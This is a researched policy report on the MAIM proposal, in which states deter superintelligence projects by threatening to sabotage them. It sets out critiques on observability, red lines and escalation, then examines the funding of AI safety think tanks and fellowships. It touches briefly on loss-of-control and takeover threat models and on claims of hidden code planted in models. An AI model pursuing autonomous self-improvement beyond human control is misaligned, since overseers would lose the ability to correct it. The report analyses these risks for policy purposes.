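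Schmidt's position is harder to reconcile with the paper. Two months before it came out, SCSP had asked Trump for several Manhattan Project-style AGI programmes. SCSP had in mind a military base near Washington for a computing cluster, which by the paper's standards is one of the worst places in the country to put it. A defender could say that SCSP wanted AGI for particular national-security uses and that the paper opposes only a bid for superintelligence, but Chinese intelligence officers would have trouble telling the two apart.

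The March paper goes further than SCSP on attacking other countries' AI. SCSP had asked for options against AGI systems already being used against the United States. Under MAIM, a state might sabotage a rival's project before the system was finished. According to the paper, the threat of sabotage would restrain the United States as well, whereas SCSP did not discuss what China might do to an American AGI cluster.

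### Selling the strategy in Washington

The centre's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quickly took the paper to policymakers. In the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, its executive director, Varun Krovi, called the paper "not a theoretical exercise" but "a call to action". The fund also used the paper's three parts to organise its advice on the White House's AI Action Plan. In *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*, it asked for compulsory location checks on advanced chips, more spying on foreign AI projects, cyber weapons that could credibly deter those projects, and stronger reporting rules for American developers. It also suggested that the government could redirect the AI Safety Institute towards enforcing export controls.

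The fund's summary of this advice is more favourable to racing than the paper was. The fund writes of keeping "our edge in the AI race" and describes deterrence as something the United States and its allies do to their competitors. It omits the paper's warning against a Manhattan Project and its point that China could also deter the United States. This was probably good lobbying, since the administration wanted to hear about American leadership. But an official who read only the summary could agree with all of it and still support a crash programme.

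The best account of how officials responded comes from Hendrycks, who had good reason to be positive. He told Frazier and colleagues that he had spent part of the previous week in Washington, including in the Eisenhower building, where many White House staff work. He said that national-security officials who took AI seriously had received the paper well, while others still regarded AI as hype. He thought the White House understood the subject better than Congress did. He didn't expect anyone to adopt the strategy at once, but he wanted officials to know it well enough that it would be "the main thing lying around" when AI suddenly became urgent.

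Journalists mostly presented the paper as a call for restraint. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, contrasted it with the review commission's proposal and with Stargate, the $500 billion AI infrastructure project Trump had announced, and emphasised transparency and international cooperation. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) presented it similarly. It added that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had recently spoken of a "new Manhattan Project" and that RAND experts found the paper's assumptions optimistic. Both articles explained the threat of sabotage, but neither said much about the weapons and chip factories that the paper also proposed.

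AI safety researchers had a more mixed reaction. A curator who promoted Hendrycks's commentary on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, praised the authors for openly discussing things that others had left unsaid, including strikes on data centres. But the curator disliked that the paper, like Aschenbrenner's essay, presented the outcome it argued for as inevitable. This looked to the curator like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy.

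## Would threats of sabotage deter a superintelligence project?

Most critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) agreed that a government might well try to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project. They doubted that the government would know when to act or would do lasting damage, and they feared the attempt would start a war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published one of the first responses, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, in the same month as the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered them and several other critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Adam Khoja works with Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety, which funds AI Frontiers, the magazine that published the reply.

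### Three claims and two conclusions

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote the most useful guide to the dispute. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers an American project that China wants to stop, and divides the argument for MAIM into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
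2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI development.
3. If China attacks, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The argument is supposed to show that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, and that the safest course is for it and China to advance slowly together while each can still sabotage the other. Someone could accept the forecast and reject the advice, for example because a nuclear war might break out along the way.

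Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent, and each of the others about 60 percent if the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. Adding just ten percentage points to each probability raises the result to 39 percent. The estimate also leaves out the outcome Hendrycks most wants, a threat that works without an attack, because Delaney counts the second claim as true only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months.

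He doubts the first claim partly because even an early superintelligence might struggle to neutralise nuclear weapons, and partly because influential people in Beijing seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence is durable, and concludes that governments have less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that a rival will get AGI first. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they have little reason to attack.

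### Can a rival see how close a project is?

A government that can't tell how far a rival has got may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains why both mistakes are likely. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms and model designs may matter as much and are harder to see. DeepSeek built R1 with much less infrastructure than leading American models needed, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said its success surprised them. Progress may also come in sudden jumps at any of a dozen or more laboratories. A government that feared sabotage would also have reason to spread false information about its own progress.

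False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of being close to superintelligence in any given year, and an intelligence agency judges correctly nine times in ten, whether or not the rival is close. In 1,000 such years, the agency would raise the alarm correctly in 45 and wrongly in 95. A president who attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. These figures are illustrative, but the same problem arises when spies make mistakes and the thing they are looking for is rare.

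Arnold fears this uncertainty would encourage governments to attack. A government that waits for better information may end up permanently subordinate to its rival, and it knows the rival is reasoning the same way.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies will watch foreign AI projects anyway, and that security at most laboratories is too lax to stop them. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after fully automated AI research, which would leave time to notice. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government with sabotage plans ready can act sooner on a mistaken assessment.

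The two countries also can't see each other's projects equally well. Arnold thinks that Chinese spies have an easier job in the United States, an open society with poorly guarded companies, than American spies have in China, although China's open models reveal a good deal. If so, China could deter an American project more reliably than the United States could deter a Chinese one.

### Would inspections help?

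Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to add AI-assisted inspections to their spying, and they call the early research on verification promising. Arnold objected in AI Frontiers that AI inspectors may not exist until after developers have passed the most important thresholds.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis identified a more basic problem with MAIM. MIRI is a non-profit whose researchers want governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Under MAIM, a government would threaten sabotage to make its rival accept inspections. But the threat works only if the government can already tell when the rival has gone too far, and it needs the inspections for that. It could threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI instead, but this would amount to blackmail, and Abecassis thinks states would have reason to resist it.

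Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with ordinary espionage and develop into international verification. They doubt that governments would hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason, and think fear of sabotage could provide one. This could work if spies were good enough to prevent a mistaken attack in the meantime, but Arnold doubts they would be.

### Where would the red line be?

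A red line is an act that a government says it will respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja draw theirs at an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research, not research in which AI only assists. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were designing its own successors.

MIRI objects that nobody could draw the line much later than this. A project doing permitted work, such as automated programming, might be only a short step from building a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A developer could also hand a little more of its research to AI each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Testing a model once would not be enough either, because developers can make it much more capable after its main training.

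Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Moscow doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO member to shoot one down, but the danger still restrains it. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds that a precise red line can let an opponent safely go right up to it.

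But everyone can see a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border, so only the response is uncertain, and that uncertainty may make a rival cautious. With AI, a government may also be unsure whether its rival has done anything, and may attack it for something it hasn't done. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.

Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments could see these more easily and would have longer to respond. An earlier line would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI and end much of the fast competition that Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to permit.

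### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Hendrycks and colleagues thought a destabilising project would be fairly easy to sabotage, but the RAND critics disagreed. Mazarr, who restated their objections in early 2026, writes that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

MIRI expects that lesser attacks would only slow the work. If saboteurs spoil a training run, the developer can return to the last good copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI chips would be harder to attack this way because they may differ in type and several organisations may run them. As better algorithms spread, smaller projects might also become dangerous, so a government would have more projects to find.

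Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading AI still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Powerful states could also cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could disperse and protect its computing, but the time and money this took would slow its progress. Delaney suggests that China might only have to claim it had planted hidden code in a model to make the American armed forces afraid to rely on it.

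The delay a saboteur needs depends on its goal. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and sabotage delays its project by six. China is then only one month behind, and there is no American monopoly, even though the project survives. But if each country delays the other by six months, the United States is still seven months ahead. A delay helps prevent a loss of control only if researchers use the time to make the system safer.

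The RAND critics also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country that gives up its project loses it for certain, so it has little more to lose by continuing and risking an attack. If a project costs 10 and superintelligence would be worth 500, even a 5 percent chance of finishing is worth 25, so the government goes ahead.

To change that government's mind, a rival would have to threaten more than the project. MIRI describes this as a move from denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, to punishment, which makes a country worse off even if its attempt succeeds. Strategists often regard punishment as less stable and more likely to escalate.

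Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to continue. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones, and protecting its data centres would use up money that could have gone to research. If it rejected every demand for talks and inspections, other governments would at least know its intentions. These benefits come from slowing a project and learning about it, not from deterring it.

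### Would an attack lead to war?

Besides cyberattacks, sabotage and missile strikes, Delaney's list of possible attacks includes the assassination of researchers and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics. He thinks China is much less likely to use the more severe methods.

Delaney notes that China apparently has no way to show Americans that a long-range missile fired at the United States carries a conventional warhead, not a nuclear one. China might therefore hesitate to strike a data centre at all, and if it did, Washington might think a nuclear war had begun.

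Threatening to hit China's data centres in return might not prevent such an attack. Mueller points out that a country losing the race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen", since it would lose less than the leader. The leader would then have to threaten something worse, which would make any exchange of attacks more dangerous.

Mueller also argues that governments may not want to build data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks wanted. Putting likely targets near civilians can discourage an attack, because the attacker has more reason to fear escalation. A country that wants to protect its AI may therefore do the opposite of what MAIM requires. Washington also could not easily make American AI vulnerable on purpose, because it is spread among several private companies and much of it is duplicated.

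Hendrycks and Khoja believe that these critics blame MAIM for dangers that would arise in any race to superintelligence. The RAND commentary called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits a bid for total dominance. They say that disrupting such a bid can be self-defence, and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A country under attack might retaliate even if the attacker had a good case for self-defence.

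Delaney's third claim requires the United States to back down. He thinks Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China might offer to slow its own AI in return. Gradual escalation would also give the two governments time to negotiate. But American leaders might think backing down looked weak, and they might assume China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

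### The limits of the nuclear comparison

Cold War deterrence depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, but MAIM requires each country to be able to strike first and succeed. Mazarr writes that this "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence. He and his RAND colleagues had warned that two governments watching for a moment of danger that is hard to identify could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

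Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier critique that Delaney also worked on, raised related doubts about whether retaliation would be reliable and whether a victim could identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM requires neither, because a government disrupts a dangerous project before it succeeds, and the prospect of failure can discourage the developers even if they never learn who was responsible. They call the nuclear parallel a teaching aid and say MAIM needs to last only for some years, until governments can move to a standoff they can verify.

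This answers the objection about retaliation, but it also removes the best evidence for MAIM. The decades without nuclear war are evidence that threats of retaliation deter, and nuclear powers have no comparable record of keeping the peace by sabotaging each other's most important projects.

The answer about identifying the attacker is weaker, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If developers think a software fault ruined their training run, they won't receive the warning. If they suspect sabotage but blame the wrong country, the attack could start a second conflict.

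### War games and alternatives

War games provide a little evidence about what governments might do. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the designers of one game report that governments sometimes use military force to stop the leader when they think they are falling behind. The designers had grown more worried about this over time. Abecassis saw something similar in tabletop exercises, where the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's AI. Both sides slowed down but kept going. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development.

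These results support Delaney's second claim, that governments would attack, much more than the idea that the threat would make a rival stop. Root's formal model at RAND has a similar result, with mutual sabotage as the dominant equilibrium. But players in a game don't risk a real war, and the designers may have decided in advance how much harm an attack can do.

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and would protect themselves through better intelligence, continued investment and resilience. Resilience is also the basis of the Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller advocate. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so there would be no single moment when an attack made sense. He concedes that the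 two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and that a sudden, obvious threshold could change how leaders see their choices.

Others would rather set rules first. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that governments halt dangerous advances while keeping access to today's safe uses of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that countries in such an agreement should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules in a country outside it. The attackers would at least be enforcing a published rule, although the country under attack might never have accepted it.

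*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines the two approaches. It would create an international organisation that controls computing resources and shares the power to deter violations with its member countries. Both schemes could clarify what counts as a violation and who decides. But governments would have to reach an agreement first, and MAIM's appeal was that they could start without one.

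### A reason to slow down, or to prepare an attack?

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAIM might not stop a determined country, and that rational states will escalate if nobody takes cooperative measures. They also think a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. MIRI accepts that states can't be expected to sit by while a rival develops AI without restriction, and Arnold calls MAIM a necessary starting point.

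However, they give officials opposite advice on how to talk about AI. The RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines when leaders might use force against a rival's programme. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever is first. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do. But MAIM works only if governments believe the stakes are very high, and Delaney's list of measures that MAIM's supporters should want includes making China more concerned about a race.

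He also lists contingency war plans and, like Hendrycks, accepts weaker protection against foreign hackers as part of such a policy. Someone who preferred that America race would want hardened data centres, dispersed training and a firm threat of retaliation. Under either approach, the armed forces would prepare for attacks on AI.

A government can make such preparations alone and in secret, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that military cyber commands need little excuse to do so. To slow down without falling behind, a government needs its rival to slow down too, and a way to check that it has. Until governments can check this, MAIM gives them a stronger reason to prepare attacks than to slow down. Delaney recommends research on verification to both supporters and opponents of MAIM, because without verification, two governments that wanted to stop would still have reason to suspect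 each other of continuing.

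## Who paid for this work, and whom did the fellowships place in government?

Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded both RAND and Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, although RAND researchers and the Center disagreed about whether governments should threaten each other's AI projects. It also funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), CNAS, the Institute for Progress and the Horizon Fellowship, which places technology specialists in government. Critics accuse the foundation of buying influence for the view that catastrophe is AI's main danger. The sums are large enough to make that a fair question, but the people it paid gave Washington quite varied advice.

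### The foundation's grants

Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them worry that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

Bordelon's Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), reported most of the early grants. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* adds a 2023 donation to Horizon from Good Ventures, the couple's other charity. The latest gift to RAND appears in Open Philanthropy's own list of grants.

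| Recipient | When | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | Setting up the centre |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Continuing its work |
| Horizon | 2022 | Almost $3 million | The first group of fellows |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | Supporting the organisation |
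| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Left to RAND's president, Jason Matheny |

Matheny could also spend the two 2023 grants to RAND as he saw fit, which is some protection against a donor who wants particular conclusions. But he had been CSET's founding director, so the foundation already knew his priorities well, and if it trusted his judgement, it had little need to give him instructions. Matheny put the $6 million into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which is separate from its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, so that gift isn't evidence of who paid for RAND's AGI exercises.

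CSET depended on the foundation for almost all its money, while RAND also had government contracts. A CSET spokesperson told Bordelon that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. CNAS received several grants to study the dangers of advanced AI, including one in 2020 for work by Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. CNAS replied that it takes money from many sources. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million in late 2022.

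Moskovitz also had ties to the companies that new rules would affect. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. He promised to put any returns into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

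After the transfer, he can no longer profit personally, but the charity still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Stan (2026) sees the same problem across the field in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Funding for groups that scrutinise AI companies could come to depend on those companies' share prices.

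### Schmidt, contractors and investors

Besides SCSP, Eric Schmidt had a philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, which indirectly paid the salary of an official in Biden's White House science office and had a similar arrangement for other staff there. Winters (2022) recounts this in *Playing Both Sides*, drawing on another Politico investigation. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies at the time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook" as Schmidt.

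Defence contractors had a more direct interest in the race. Palantir and Scale AI both sold AI to the Pentagon and urged it to spend more on AI to counter China. According to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period, and Scale won one worth $249 million in 2022. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund.

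Investors also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to most AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. That is more than CSET received from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The fund promised to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". But according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and by then groups favouring safety rules had also become major election funders.

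### How a Horizon fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, had helped launch CSET and recruit its staff. He found that people who understood AI often had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he says Open Philanthropy agreed to host a trial fellowship because he had no non-profit of his own. After one round, Horizon became a separate organisation.

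Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 fellows, who go through four stages:

1. **Selection.** Applicants answer written questions, give interviews and references, and do a short paid work test. They don't need experience of policy.
2. **Training.** From January to March, fellows study part-time and mostly online. They learn how the federal government works and how to write memos, then meet policy specialists in Washington.
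3. **Matching.** Fellows choose which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, and nearly all of them find a place.
4. **Placement.** Junior fellows work for six months and others for a year, with a possible second term. Horizon pays them, but the host directs their work.

Horizon's junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, earn $78,000. Ordinary fellows earn $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. Zwetsloot said he tried not to set pay so high that Horizon attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

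The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies, so the host gets a specialist at little or no cost. Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out to Bordelon that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund congressional fellows. These are real precedents, but they are not wholly separate from Horizon, which has given TechCongress $240,000 and the association $150,000, according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, a compilation of tax filings.

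Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, who wants stricter limits, thinks congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws from which its backers might gain. Horizon relies on supervision by the host and on its own policy of refusing money from anyone who appears to want particular policy outcomes. That policy would rule out a crude attempt to buy a law, but it would still allow money from a donor who simply expects that people who understand AI will share his worries about it.

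David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. Tax filings don't show this. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon received more than $11 million in 2024 through donor-advised funds, which are accounts that donors hold at a larger charity. The filing names the charity instead of the donor. One such charity, the National Philanthropic Trust, gave $7.5 million of the total and listed the purpose as "HEALTH".

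### Where the fellows went

By early 2026, Horizon had placed more than 100 people, according to one of its job advertisements on MisuJob. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows working for Republican members of Congress and six for Democrats. Others went to the White House, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

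Fifteen fellows are not many for a Congress of 535 members, but some worked in offices that were influential on AI policy. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied mainly on three senators for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a licensing system for AI companies, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

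Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, including at the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. One fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee joined its permanent staff. If the fellowships have changed policy, they may have done so mostly through these later careers, long after Horizon stopped paying the fellows' salaries.

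### Politico's charges and the replies

Bordelon's October 2023 article presented the fellows as part of a network pushing Washington to prioritize the risk of an AI apocalypse. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that senators would neglect harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and weaker privacy. She also thought licensing requirements would protect the leading companies, because few others could meet them.

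Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that the rules would impose costs on the richest companies but spare smaller ones with less dangerous systems. Both sides could be right, since a small company making a modest product would escape the rules, while one trying to catch up with OpenAI would have to satisfy them on a much smaller budget. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners", which doesn't fit the idea that the companies and the foundation were following a single plan.

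Levine said the foundation had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not screen them for belief in long-term AI risks. Yet in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The document suggests that the first round was aimed partly at people who shared the foundation's concerns. Horizon later dropped the wording from its site.

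In April 2023, the month of the $5.5 million grant, RAND's Jeff Alstott sent a licensing plan to a network of policy groups and said about 40 congressional staff had already seen it. He wrote that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said this was because the plan was unfinished. He also said strict guidelines prevented funders from influencing RAND's analysis.

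That December Politico reported that RAND staff had also given the White House substantial drafts for Biden's executive order on AI, especially the section that made companies report on their most powerful models. RAND said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. An AI researcher quoted by Liberty Nation said RAND had turned from a "technical assistance operation" into an "influence operation". *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, reported that some RAND employees also worried that RAND had become a vehicle for the ideas of effective altruists.

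Think tanks exist partly to supply drafts to officials who want them, so RAND's help with the order was fairly ordinary. There is better reason to complain that Alstott privately circulated a licensing plan, because people who disagreed with it had no chance to answer. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the October investigation for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. The word fits Alstott's email better than the fellowships, many of which Bordelon found on Horizon's own website.

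### Did the money buy a race or a slowdown?

The fellows whose work is public worked on a wide range of issues. One at the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked to support export controls. Another, at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces those controls, studied whether they could reduce the combined risks of AI and biotechnology. The House Science Committee said its fellow advanced priorities that included American competitiveness. A fellow at the health department helped run a free Covid test programme. Some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI and warning against burdensome regulation.

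None of this is a campaign for a Manhattan Project. Export controls are part of the race argument, but people also support them for other reasons. Many effective altruists want them because they think China has few safeguards on AI research and would use the technology for military purposes.

The grantees were no more uniform. Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had informed both new export controls and the coming executive order, so RAND was helping both to restrain China and to regulate American companies. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited a RAND draft for the "entente strategy," in which allied democracies would build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. This is much of the race argument in a more cooperative form. RAND later published Frelinger and Mueller's case against an all-out race.

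Transformer's complaint is therefore nearly the opposite of the one Bordelon's critics make. It names CSET and RAND, along with Schmidt and SCSP, among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking when its officials came to believe that whoever reached AGI first would dominate. The two complaints are compatible, because someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has a reason both to test American models and to keep chips from China. The foundation's money probably helped spread that expectation in Washington, and officials who shared it could support safety rules, a race or both.

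Rounds had a Horizon fellow in 2023. In 2025 he called for "breakneck speed" when he opened the hearing at which RAND's Jim Mitre testified. If anyone placed the fellow in his office to make him cautious, they had little success.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, used Politico's findings to make a partisan charge in a letter to Matheny. He linked RAND's work on the executive order to what he called the Biden administration's censorship of social media. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz and Tuna finance the foundation, which gave money to OpenAI. Cruz also described all $16 million that RAND received in 2023 as money for AI risk, although Bordelon had reported that $10 million of it was for biosecurity.

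The attacks grew much louder in September 2026, after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned about the pace of AI. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military, and his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called its ideology dangerous. The same month, the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). In October the Stanford Review, a student paper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

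Matheny founded CSET, ran RAND, joined the trust that oversees Anthropic and at one time sat on Horizon's advisory board. Shared donors and friends do connect these organizations, but they don't show that anyone gave orders. Those who call the network a front for regulation also have to explain why some fellows wrote against regulation and why many people outside the network are worried about AI. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that 63 percent of Americans in a recent Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. They describe the attacks on the network as a way to discredit that wider anxiety before it leads to legislation.

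Donors often choose people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner acknowledged in its article on officials who had moved from CSET to the Biden White House. Offices that take fellows often do the same. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. The fellow may have suggested the bill, or Banks may have wanted a fellow who knew about chips because he already planned to act. His office did not respond to the Examiner. Determining which explanation is right would require knowing what Banks thought before the fellow arrived.

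Donors can influence whom policymakers hear from without changing anyone's mind. The month before Bordelon's article, civil rights and consumer groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill about AI systems already in use. Raji thought the other side was far better funded and organised than their loose alliance.

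## Why did AI safety groups argue from competition with China?

The groups that worried about AI catastrophe were well organised, as Deborah Raji had complained. But after the 2024 elections they had to persuade a Congress that cared much more about China than about AI safety. Several began asking for things that China hawks also wanted, above all tighter controls on chips. By December 2026 this had brought them powerful Republican allies and a good chance of new export laws, but much less support for rules on American AI.

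### From responsible AI to American leadership

In November 2024 eleven organisations asked congressional leaders to finish the "bipartisan responsible AI bills" that committees had already approved. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, published the letter and signed it. The other signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode. That same week, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a programme to race to AGI.

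Republicans controlled Congress and the White House from January 2025, so an AI safety group that needed their support had good reason to begin with the argument about competition with China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund did this in March 2025, when it promoted the paper "Superintelligence Strategy" to the new administration.

The groups also had to make up for lost time. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a May 2025 talk to technologists visiting Washington, Beall (2025) recalled that many people in the field had once thought it dangerous to discuss AGI with Washington at all, because doing so might accelerate the risks they feared. He thought their silence had left many officials unaware that AGI could come soon.

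### Beall's two races

On 25 June 2025, Beall made his argument to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The hearing opened with an appeal for "an America first AI policy" and support for a bill to track exported chips (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). In his written statement, Beall (2025) said he was grateful for the headlines about an AI race with China, but that there were two races.

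Beall described two races. The first is with China for economic, military and political advantage, and he thought America could win it. The second is the race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time and our own creation" and said "cannot be won – only survived." He thought any nation that built superintelligence under present conditions might cause an existential crisis, though a hostile nation would be especially dangerous.

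He proposed a policy in three parts:

- **Protect.** Stop Chinese military researchers from buying, stealing or downloading American technology.
- **Promote.** Get AI to the armed forces in days rather than months, sell American AI to allies, and deregulate.
- **Prepare.** Be open to a narrow dialogue with Beijing about superintelligence, and perhaps a treaty if each side could verify what the other was doing.

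The order was good salesmanship. A China hawk could agree with the first two parts before hearing about the treaty.

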